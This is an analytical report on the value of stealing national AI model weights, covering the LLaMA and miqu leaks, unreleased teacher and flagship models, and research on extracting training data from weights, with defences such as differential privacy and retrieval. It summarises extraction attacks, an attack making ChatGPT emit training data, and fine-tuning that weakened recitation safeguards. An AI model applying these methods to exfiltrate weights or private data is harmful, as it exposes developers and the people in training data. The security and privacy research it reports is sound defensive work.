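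Distilling closed models may get harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, IBTimes UK reports, and anonymous sources say Chinese companies responded by turning to OpenAI. If every American company blocked distillation this effectively, some rivals might consider stealing frontier weights instead. Stealing a national model wouldn't help them, since they would learn less from it than from the free models they already have.

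But distillation can replace only the capability that theft would provide. It doesn't produce an exact copy to test attacks on, and it is a poor way to extract documents the original has memorised. It also doesn't involve breaking into the developer's network, so it gives the attacker no access to keep.

### What happened after LLaMA and miqu leaked

The two best-known leaks of model weights are the closest thing to a historical test. Both models trailed the frontier at the time, but neither was weaker than the best free model.

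Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and on 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. LLaMA was less capable than the models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. But in Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, and no other model that people could download and run on modest hardware came close to it.

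Hobbyists started using the leaked LLaMA weights almost immediately. Within a week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford presented Alpaca, which they made by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA further on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, at a cost of less than $600. Others soon applied the same distillation method to the leaked weights.

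Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the leak could help people commit fraud, write malware and harass others. By then the advantage of having the leaked file was disappearing. In late May the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon-40B, a national model that for a while ranked above LLaMA on a public leaderboard, although the ranking depended on how the leaderboard calculated one of its tests. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The number of months in the capability term was therefore between three and five.

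It is hard to say whether the leak did much harm, because free models of similar quality arrived so soon that investigators would struggle to tell a scam written with leaked LLaMA from one written with a legal model. The leak's clearest effect was on software, where the tools people built for the leaked model became standard for running open-weight models, including later national ones.

The leak from Mistral, France's national champion, was smaller. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a heavily compressed model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral Medium, which the company offered only as a hosted service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He said that the copy was watermarked and that Mistral had made this old model for a few early customers by retraining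 Llama 2, a free American model.

Mistral didn't fight the leak. Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader consider giving credit. Hobbyists converted the files back to 16 bits to train them further, but this could not restore the precision that compression had removed. On 26 February Mistral announced a stronger model, Mistral Large, and a partnership with Microsoft, so the leak did it no visible commercial damage. The leaked model's advantage lasted less than three months, until Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's own Mixtral 8x22B gave everyone a free model of about the same quality or better in April.

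Neither leaker had to break in, and both had an audience because the models beat anything people could freely download. Few people would have downloaded an anonymous copy of a model worse than the best free one, and its developer might never have confirmed the leak. The lack of famous leaks of weaker models is therefore only weak evidence that nobody takes them.

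## When is an unreleased version stronger than the released one?

A national developer that gives its models away may still hold a better one that it hasn't released. It may have built a large model to train the small ones it publishes, kept its best model for paying customers, finished a model but not yet published it, or shelved a big training run that went badly. Outsiders can't get these files legally, so stealing them makes more sense than stealing the public models. To be worth stealing, though, they must also beat the best free model, and the national examples so far mostly don't.

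### Teacher models

Large models are expensive to run, so a developer may train one mainly to improve smaller ones. The large model is the teacher, the small one is the student, and the method is distillation, here inside a single company. The teacher reads a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this quantity:

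loss = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when p and q are equal for every token. If the text is "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training shows the student only that the next word was "Canberra". A teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent, "Sydney" 7 per cent and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible.

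Someone who steals a teacher model's weights can get its full output probabilities for as many texts as they like, whereas a rival who distils a model through an interface usually sees only the finished answers. But anyone can also get full probabilities from open-weight models, so a stolen teacher helps only if it is stronger than those models are.

SK Telecom openly calls A.X K1, its model with 519 billion parameters, a teacher. Kim Tae-yoon, who runs the company's model development, told Computer Weekly in *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* that it would supply knowledge to models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. But SK Telecom published A.X K1 on Hugging Face in early 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. On 29 July it did the same with A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, according to Herald Business' *SK Telecom unveils 688-billion-parameter AI model ahead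 of government evaluation*.

The versions that SK Telecom keeps back are smaller than the ones it publishes. In *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포…"AI 생태계 활성화 기여 목적"*, 서 (2026) reports that the company is testing A.X K2 Light, a compact model for industrial sites, with its partners. Herald Business reports that it also supplies a lightweight version to the chipmaker SK hynix for drafting documents. These models would take less computing power to run than the full model that anyone can download, but they are probably less capable. They may have been trained on the partners' internal documents, in which case a thief might want them for that data. The only larger model SK Telecom has mentioned is a successor with a trillion parameters, which was still in development in the summer.

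The best-known teacher model that a developer kept back is Llama 4 Behemoth, from the American company Meta. On 5 April 2025 Meta published two other Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and said that Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and had helped to train Maverick, was still in training. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and in July the New York Times reported that the company's new AI leadership had discussed abandoning it. Meta never published the weights.

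A thief who took Behemoth that spring would have had to move about four terabytes and then find the chips to run it. By Meta's own figures, the model solved 95.0 per cent of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and 73.7 per cent of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's R1, which had been free to download since January and was about a third of the size, scored 97.3 and 71.5 per cent by DeepSeek's figures. The comparison favours R1 somewhat, because R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers and Behemoth did not. A thief with enough computing power could have trained Behemoth to reason too. Meta could have done the same with more chips and better knowledge of the model, but it still didn't release Behemoth.

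A developer that shelves a large model has usually decided that the gain doesn't justify the cost of running it, and a thief would face the same cost. Larger models also aren't reliably stronger, as Korea's August evaluation showed.

### Flagships sold through an interface

Some national developers publish small models and charge for the best one. Naver, the Korean internet company whose cloud arm was in the national contest until January 2026, published three models of up to 3 billion parameters in April 2025 but kept its flagship, HyperCLOVA X, for customers. In August 2025 the Saudi state-owned company Humain opened a chat service that ran on ALLaM 34B, while the downloadable version had 7 billion parameters. Japan's Preferred Networks, which has had government help with computing power, began selling PLaMo 2.0 Prime through an interface in May 2025 and published smaller PLaMo models alongside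 it.

These flagships were unavailable to anyone without a stolen copy. But their developers promote them mostly for Korean, Arabic and Japanese, and a few extra points in those languages wouldn't justify stealing them. All three were also small or old compared with the Chinese open-weight models of 2026.

Other programmes have less unreleased work to steal. India's BharatGen project, led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received government money in 2025 to build models of up to a trillion parameters, but that is a target and not yet a model someone could copy. The Swiss consortium published both sizes of Apertus and the intermediate checkpoints.

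Mistral kept a flagship private for longer than most. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) dates Medium 3 to 7 May 2025. The company sold the model through its interface and to companies that wanted to host it themselves, while giving away the smaller Mistral Small 3. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, noticed a hint at the bottom of the announcement that Mistral would soon open a bigger model, "something 'large' over the next few weeks". If that meant Mistral Large 3, the release took almost seven months.

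The longest that a stolen copy can keep an advantage is simple to calculate:

length of advantage = date when an equally good model becomes free − date of the theft

The free model may come from the developer or from someone else, whichever releases one first. For a copy of Medium 3 stolen on the day it went on sale, Mistral's next candidate was Large 3, which came out with open weights 209 days later, on 2 December 2025. Mistral first opened the Medium line with Medium 3.5, whose weights it put on Hugging Face on 28 April 2026, as heise online's *Mistral AI* reports. That was 356 days after Medium 3 went on sale.

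Seven months is a long time in this field, but other companies had started giving away strong models before those seven months began. Mistral said Medium 3 was much better than leading open models such as Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick was a weak comparison, since DeepSeek's R1 was already free and did better than either model on hard reasoning problems. Medium 3 was cheaper to run than R1, and a company might have paid for that, but a foreign intelligence service would hardly have broken into Mistral to get it.

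### The 23 days of Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is the best recent test because Mistral opened a preview to customers on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights later that month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 27 October as the release date, while news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gave the end of the month. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, 23 days after the preview opened.

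The published model was also better than the one customers had been using. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning. This raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work in a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 per cent.

| Model | Could anyone download it on 6 October? | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
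|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | 21% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | No | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Yes | 40% |
| Mistral Large 4, final | No, free from 29 October | 41% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | No | 60.9% |

Mistral supplied the scores for its own model and the Chinese models. The figure for Mythos 5.1, a closed model, comes from Nolan (2026), *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

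A thief who copied the preview on 6 October would have had it for 23 days before Mistral released a better model for free. But the preview was already 12 points behind GLM-5.3 on this test, so it offered no capability advantage even on the first day. It also scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis also found the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, so the thief would have paid more to run a weaker model.

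Even in cybersecurity, the preview was presumably weaker than both the final version and a free model, although Downing describes a cyber test as its best result. The final version of Large 4 and Xiaomi's free MiMo-V2.6-Pro both scored 79 per cent on CyberGym-E2E, in which a model has to find, reproduce and repair real memory faults in open-source programs. The extra training had improved Large 4's cyber scores too, so the preview presumably scored lower.

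A thief would have done slightly better by copying the nearly finished model on 22 October. That copy would have led GLM-5.3 by at most one point on Terminal-Bench for a week, a gap Nolan treats as a tie. Mistral itself says the final model still trailed the Chinese open models on the general index, and Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, places it in the middle of the pack.

A thief who stole the file before 6 October would have had more time to use it, but the model would have been worse. The score rose 13 points in three weeks, so each checkpoint went out of date quickly. The thief could continue the training, but that takes chips, practice tasks and people who know how to do it, and anyone with all three would do better to start from GLM-5.3.

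Copying the file might have taken the whole time between the preview and the release of the better version. Maier gives the model's size as about 1.05 trillion parameters, or 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits each. If Mistral had limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the copy would have taken about 24 days. A thief who started on the morning of the preview would have finished on 30 October, a day after the better version appeared on Hugging Face. Without a limit, copying would have taken only hours, and there is no public information about Mistral's limits. A thief who only wanted to try the preview could have paid for it, at half price for the first two weeks.

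Mistral still has versions of Large 4 that the public can't download. Before the release, it planned to give security experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised variant, news.at reports. The 23 days don't apply to these versions, which may never be released. Neither report gives a score for them, so it is unclear whether the specialised variant is more capable or just refuses less.

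### Would a stolen internal model speed up AI research?

Some security specialists think that counting the months until a free model catches up misses the main danger. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the models American laboratories use internally matter more than their public ones, because they include future releases still in testing and systems that help to build the next generation. The Cipher Brief published this opinion piece before the US government released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A rival who stole an internal model could use it to write code and generate training data for its own models, or distil it into smaller ones and so get round American limits on chip exports.

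This would change the calculation of marginal value. Suppose a rival's researchers work m times as fast with the stolen model as they would with the best free one, and that they keep this advantage for t months. Then:

months of progress gained = (m − 1) × t

If the stolen model doubled the speed of the thief's researchers for three months, they would gain three months of progress. They would keep that gain after free models caught up, because by then they would have built a better model of their own. The capability term omits this gain because it falls to zero as soon as a free model matches the stolen one. The formula still tends to overstate the thief's gain, because researchers who come up with ideas faster may have to wait for chips to test them.

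The argument works for frontier laboratories. But for a national model, m has to be greater than one relative to a free model such as GLM-5.3, and no national model is known to meet that condition. Large 4 came closest. Its final version matched GLM-5.3 on programming, which is a large part of AI research but not all of it, and was about 20 points behind Mythos 5.1. A laboratory that wanted a faster research assistant would have gained almost nothing from Large 4, and perhaps a good deal from Mythos.

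Mistral could have a much stronger unannounced model, but its limited computing power makes this unlikely. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to Maier, and its vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that its 10-megawatt cluster was a fraction of what competitors use. A second, much better model would have needed the same machines. Korea's ministry is giving its teams even fewer chips. Companies that need investors and customers, or have to pass a government evaluation, also have good reason to show their best work.

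A classified state project would have no reason to release its model, and outsiders might not hear of it for years. It would still need thousands of chips, engineers who can use them, and a model better than the ones Chinese companies give away. Outside the United States and China, few governments could manage that in secret.

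## Can training data be recovered from stolen weights?

Training data can sometimes be recovered from stolen weights, but only in part. Weights don't contain documents in readable form, yet researchers have got language models to reproduce phone numbers, newspaper articles and one entire novel. A weak model may therefore be worth stealing for the text its developer trained it on, even when a better model is free. How much a thief could recover depends mostly on how the model was trained. A thief will recover very little of any single document from a model trained in one pass over trillions of tokens of web text, but may recover a good deal more from one trained in several passes over a few thousand internal memos, especially if the thief can also get the public model it started from.

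### How a model comes to memorise text

Most of what a model learns from its training text is general, such as grammar and common facts, but some words can't be predicted from general patterns. In the sentence "The delegation will stay at the Hotel Adler until 14 March", a model with no information about the trip can predict "the" and "until", but not the hotel or the date. It can lower its error on those words only by memorizing them. Training on a document once is rarely enough for that, because each step changes the weights very slightly and later steps partly undo the change.

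Researchers usually count a passage as memorised if the model gives its exact wording a probability far too high to be chance. That probability is a product with one factor for each token:

probability of a 50-token passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every token in a 50-token passage a 90 per cent chance, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. So even a half-per-cent chance of an exact match means that the model gives nearly every token a high probability, which almost never happens with text it didn't train on. Extraction then requires getting the model to output the passage, and this can fail even for a memorised passage if nobody finds a prompt that produces it.

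Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that if a passage appeared ten times, models produced it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. Training on the same data several times has a similar effect. Larger models also memorise more than smaller ones.

The size of the training set also matters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text, then gave each model the first half of a 64-token sequence and checked whether it completed the second half exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every sequence. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for sequences the models had never seen, which means the remaining successes came from prediction rather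 than memory.

### What researchers have extracted

In the first large demonstration, in December 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*) had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 samples that looked as if they might come from its training data. OpenAI confirmed that more than 600 were exact copies. In the best of the 18 set-ups, 67 per cent of the selected samples came from the training data. One sample correctly gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the sequences appeared in only one training document, though possibly many times within it. GPT-2 had gone through its 40 gigabytes of text about 12 times, far more than most later models go through their general training data.

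*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) repeated the exercise on newer and larger models and found that an attacker could extract gigabytes of training text from openly available ones. It covered several models whose developers had published the weights but not the data, including Mistral 7B and the Emirati model Falcon. Memorised text is a small share of what such models write, at 0.135 per cent of tokens for GPT-2 and 0.031 per cent for OPT, a Meta model of similar size. But someone who has the weights can generate as much text as their chips allow, and a million tokens from GPT-2 would contain about 1,350 memorised ones. The paper also describes an attack that made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its usual rate, so a chatbot that rarely recites training data in normal use may still have memorised a good deal of it.

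Such averages hide large differences between documents. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50 tokens of a passage, would produce exactly the next 50. The table gives the share of each of two novels that lay in passages with a probability of at least 1 per cent.

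| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Developers had trained all three models on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3 as a whole, yet Cooper and colleagues got it to write out *Harry Potter* almost word for word from the first few words of the opening line. The output scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. As with *Sandman Slim*, even the largest models had barely memorised most of the 200 books.

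Popularity explains part of the difference, since people quote famous books widely online. Training choices explain some of the rest. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4 and 6 per cent, though both had probably trained on at least parts of the book.

Longer prompts can extract more memorised text, which may be the most useful finding for a thief. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with a prompt of 50 tokens from the book, and nearly 80 per cent with 800 tokens. An intelligence service that already has the first two pages of a secret report is therefore much better placed to get the rest out of a model than one that knows only its title.

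### The most that a model could store

The number of weights sets a ceiling on how much text a model can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured it by training models on random sequences. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so any success in predicting them must come from storage. The amount stored grew with the size of the data set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each parameter. The ceiling follows by multiplication:

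upper limit in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Other researchers have found lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on invented facts and found about 2 bits per parameter after the models had seen each fact 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts published estimates at 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), however, used the random-sequence test on another family of models and found only about 0.8 bits.

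The next table applies these rates to a model with 8 billion parameters and to a fine-tuning add-on with 40 million, a plausible size for an add-on to a model this large. Developers often leave the original weights alone and train a small extra set on top, which is cheaper and produces a much smaller file.

| Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | Add-on with 40 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
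| 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 18 MB |
| 2 | 2 GB | 10 MB |
| 0.8 | 0.8 GB | 4 MB |

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured models of at most 20 million parameters, all trained from scratch. Both columns are therefore extrapolations, and the add-on column is the less reliable one.

Suppose a good model is about as uncertain of the next token in ordinary text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. It then needs about 3 bits of extra information per token to reproduce the text exactly, because 2³ = 8. The 18-megabyte add-on holds 144 million bits, enough for 48 million tokens, or roughly 36 million words. If a ministry fine-tuned on 20,000 documents of 1,000 words each, all 20 million words would fit. At the lowest rate, 0.8 bits per parameter, about 8,000 of those documents would fit.

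The same calculation gives a very different result for general training data. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if all 3.6 gigabytes stored exact copies, they would hold about 9.6 billion tokens, or one in every 1,560. The weights therefore can't contain most of the training documents word for word.

Actual recovery is far below these limits, even for small data sets. A model trained on real text uses most of its weights for general patterns, because learning those lowers its error on far more text than memorizing any single document would. Ordinary fine-tuning also stops after a few passes over the data, whereas the limits come from training for a million steps.

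Another reason is that a partly stored passage is nearly useless to a thief. At the assumed 3 bits per token, a 50-token passage takes 150 bits. If the model has stored half of them, the chance that it outputs the exact passage is 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 3.8 × 10²². The chance reaches 1 in 1,000, the lowest that Cooper and colleagues count as extraction, only when the model has stored about 140 of the 150 bits. A model can therefore hold a lot of information about a set of documents even if nobody can extract a full paragraph from it.

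Compression can lower the limit further. *Physics of Language Models* found that storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce a model's capacity, but that using 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A thief who took only a 4-bit version because it was quicker to copy might lose much of the memorised text that made the theft worthwhile.

### Why a fine-tune gives away more

Many national models, and most private versions that a ministry or company would order, are fine-tunes of public models. Their training data is the easiest to recover because the special training set is small, the developer usually trains on it more than once, and the thief can compare the stolen model with the public original. Any difference between the two comes from the extra training. If the fine-tune is stored as an add-on to the public model, the stolen file contains only that difference.

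Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tested how well training data can be approximated by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned public models on 10,000 examples, then searched a pool of other public documents for those that would have shifted the original weights in the same direction. They trained a fresh model on 1,000 of these documents, labelled by the fine-tuned model, and it sorted news articles into four topics with 80 per cent accuracy. A model trained on randomly chosen documents reached 65 per cent, and one trained on the real data reached 88. Two other tasks were harder, and on film reviews the method raised accuracy only from 55 to 64 per cent, compared with 81 for the real data.

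This method finds substitutes for the training text rather than reconstructing it. In a second experiment, with Llama models fine-tuned on web documents, the selected documents made good training material but were hardly more similar to the real ones than a random selection was. That would be enough for a competitor who wants a model that does the same job, but not for a spy who wants to know what the documents contain. The method got better at finding the real training examples when the researchers put some of them into the pool, so an intelligence service that had already stolen some of a ministry's files could use the weights to identify which ones the ministry had trained on.

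The comparison can also reveal what the training was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and recorded how the internal calculations differed. The differences alone pointed to the subject of the training. The team then gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask the models up to five questions, and had it identify the purpose of the training. It named the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models and got most of the specific details right for 30 per cent. An agent that could only chat with the models, asking up to 50 questions, managed 39 per cent and 1 per cent.

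So a thief who stole a defence ministry's fine-tune might learn that the ministry had trained it on submarine maintenance, which can itself be a secret, without recovering a single manual. But Minder and colleagues warn that the traces in their models were unusually strong because each model had trained on a large set of texts about one topic. Training for a broader specialism left weaker traces, and fine-tuning a model to be a general chat assistant left few or none. A model for a whole ministry, trained on personnel rules, budgets and correspondence as well, would probably fall between the single-topic models and the chat assistant.

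Attempts to recover the actual text have had very different results. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on emails from the energy company Enron, which are public and often used as a stand-in for private correspondence. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Before fine-tuning, the researchers could recover almost none of the emails. After five passes through the data, between 18 and 35 per cent of what they extracted was correct, depending on which part of an email they used as a prompt.

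*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much lower rates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on a set of reasoning problems. Prompting with the topic of a problem recovered 1.19 per cent of the training examples nearly word for word. Prompting with opening words recovered 0.37 per cent, even though the researchers had tampered with the training data in that test to make extraction easier. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the other study measured the share of the output that was correct, not the share of training examples recovered. Still, they suggest that a thief would probably recover fragments of a ministry's files rather than all of them.

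Counting only exact copies may also understate how much training data can be recovered. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2, whose American developers have published all its training data, so the researchers could check every result. They had the 13-billion-parameter version write a million texts in its chat format and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples from one stage of its later training. Almost none counted as memorised when they compared the texts letter by letter, but they found at least ten times as many matches when they compared meaning, using a model that converts text into numbers.

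One of the matches was a multiple-choice arithmetic question. OLMo 2 had reproduced the question and the right answer but changed all four wrong answers. A rival developer would find the altered question just as useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 930,000 texts extracted in this way, and it came close to a model trained on the original data on most tests. It scored 78 per cent on school mathematics, against 74 for the model trained on the original data, but did clearly worse on following precise instructions, at 50 per cent against 66. A developer that had paid lawyers or doctors to write thousands of training examples could lose much of that investment if its weights were stolen.

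If the changed figures in the four wrong answers had been bank account numbers or radio frequencies, the extracted text would have looked genuine but been useless to a spy.

Fine-tuning can also bring back text from earlier training. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface, and the model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles it had already been trained on. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the articles and had only weakened the safeguards trained into ChatGPT against reciting memorized text. A thief who has the weights can fine-tune them without any developer watching, so training a model not to repeat confidential text offers little protection once the weights are stolen.

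### Telling real text from invention

Nearly all of these researchers could check their results against the true training data. Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI, Cooper and colleagues had the books, and Barbero and colleagues had the published data set. A thief who steals a ministry's model has no such way to check, and a fine-tuned model writes convincing memos whether it is reproducing real ones or making them up.

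The experiments suggest that most of what a thief extracted would be wrong. In the GPT-2 study, only about a third of the 1,800 samples were real training data, even after the researchers had sorted the output with several statistical tests. In the Enron study, at least 65 per cent of the extracted text was wrong. A report with a real project name, an invented budget and a date off by a month could mislead a foreign service more than no report would.

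A very high probability for an exact wording is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, if the passage is long and unusual enough. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on books published after Meta had finished training Llama 3.1. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to their threshold. In one novel, the most likely passage had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. But the test works best for someone who already has the text. An intelligence service could use it to confirm that a ministry trained on a particular stolen memo. It would be much less help in finding a memo the service has never seen.

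Even that confirmation has limits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues predicted that for modern models, which have at least a hundred training tokens per parameter, the simplest test of whether a model trained on a given passage does no better than chance on an average passage. Their prediction is for general training, and the test should work better on a fine-tune of a few thousand documents, which has far fewer tokens per parameter.

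The passages that are easiest to extract are often the least interesting. In Cooper and colleagues' experiments, models that had memorised almost nothing else of a book could still reproduce its copyright notice, because the same wording appears in thousands of books. A ministry's fine-tuned model would probably be best at reproducing letterheads, standard clauses and the wording of published laws. But code names, the titles of internal units and the names of senior staff also recur across many documents, and they are short enough for a thief to check against other sources.

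### What deduplication and differential privacy achieve

The cheapest defence is deduplication, removing repeated text before training. Carlini and colleagues recommend it but say it can't prevent all attacks. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, and the model still leaked strings that appeared in only one document. Official files are also hard to deduplicate, because the same paragraph turns up in a draft, a briefing and a reply to parliament with a few words changed. Software that looks for exact copies will miss most of these. Deduplication also doesn't help if the developer trains on the same data 50 times.

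The Swiss developers of Apertus trained it with a method that leaves a small share of the tokens in each passage out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model never gets a complete passage to memorize, so its recitation tends to break off at one of the omitted tokens. The developers reported that this strongly reduced word-for-word recall without making the model worse at other tasks. The method does less to hide a document's general content, which may be all a spy needs.

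Another approach is to control what the model outputs. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) splits the fine-tuning data in two, trains a separate model on each half and combines their predictions, so that a passage only one of them has seen is less likely to appear. In the test, each model trained on 3,000 examples for 50 passes, which made it memorise far more than a normal fine-tune would. The defence makes sense for a service that people use through an interface, but it wouldn't stop a thief who had copied both models and could run one of them alone.

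Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee about the weights themselves. The developer limits how far any single record can move the weights at each step and adds random noise. If D and D′ are two data sets that differ by one record, then for any set R of possible trained models:

Pr[training on D gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in R] + δ

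The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the trained model, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including a particular memo in the training data makes any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. A thief studying the weights can then learn very little that depends on that memo alone, whatever method they use.

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If each memo is a record and 50 memos mention the same secret project, the protection for the project weakens to e⁵⁰, which is no protection. Carlini and colleagues say more generally that the method works if developers apply it at the appropriate record level. A ministry might need to count everything about one person or one operation as a single record, and it would have to sort its files that way before training.

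The method also lengthens training and usually makes the model less accurate, Carlini and colleagues wrote, because the noise drowns out rare facts first. None of the leading models at the time used it. In September 2025, Google published VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it trained with differential privacy from the start. By Google's account, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. These drawbacks are smaller if the developer starts from a good public model and applies the noise only while fine-tuning on the confidential data, but rare facts also matter most when that data is a small set of unusual documents.

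Mixing in unrelated text is an easier way to hide the subject of a fine-tune. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web documents to the specialized training set, and even one for every ten specialized documents noticeably weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average score was no higher than the score for naming only the broad subject. In some cases, the mixing also made the model learn the intended material less well.

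A government can also keep its documents out of the weights. When someone asks a question, the model can search a separate database and read only the files that person may see. A thief who copied the weights would also have to break into the database to get the documents. The developer loses some benefits of fine-tuning, such as fluency in a ministry's own terms and abbreviations. A stolen search log could also be as revealing as the files.

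## Which national models have been trained on government or defence data?

There is good public evidence of only one national model trained on a large body of secret material. Israeli military intelligence built it to understand spoken Arabic, using intercepted Palestinian conversations. France, South Korea and Ukraine have announced training on defence data or state records, but none has confirmed that a finished model was trained on secret files. Other governments have put a general model on an internal server, and its weights contain nothing about the government.

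### Three ways to connect a model to government files

A defence ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its fuel depots could train a model on its files, usually by fine-tuning a public one. The weights would then store some of the text, though extraction experiments have found such storage patchy and unreliable. Every user gets the same weights, so the ministry can't easily let logistics staff ask about the depots while stopping the press office from doing so.

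A government could instead keep its files in a separate database and use a method called retrieval. Software splits the files into passages and indexes them. When an official asks how much diesel a depot holds, the software finds the passages closest to the question, checks that the official may read them (if it has been set up properly), and gives them to the model with the question. The model answers from those passages, and its weights retain nothing from them.

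The simplest option is to install a general model on the ministry's network and let staff paste in whatever they are working on. This also leaves the weights unchanged, though the server's logs may keep what staff enter.

Nobody appears to have counted how often governments use each design, but at least one large deployment relies on general models. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* reports that the French armed forces' GenIAl platform, which opened in December 2024, passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. It offers a chatbot, translation and summaries on the ministry's own network, using open-weight models and Elasticsearch, a document search database. The use of Elasticsearch suggests that the platform retrieves documents for the models, although the article doesn't specify which files the database holds.

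The ministry regularly replaces GenIAl's models with newer ones, which helps explain why training on internal files seems rare. A ministry that fine-tunes has to repeat the work for each new model. With retrieval, it can change the model and keep the database. It can also delete an outdated file, which is very hard once a model has been trained on it. Public cases may understate how common training is, since a government that trains a model on its secrets has good reason not to announce it.

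| Programme | Design | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
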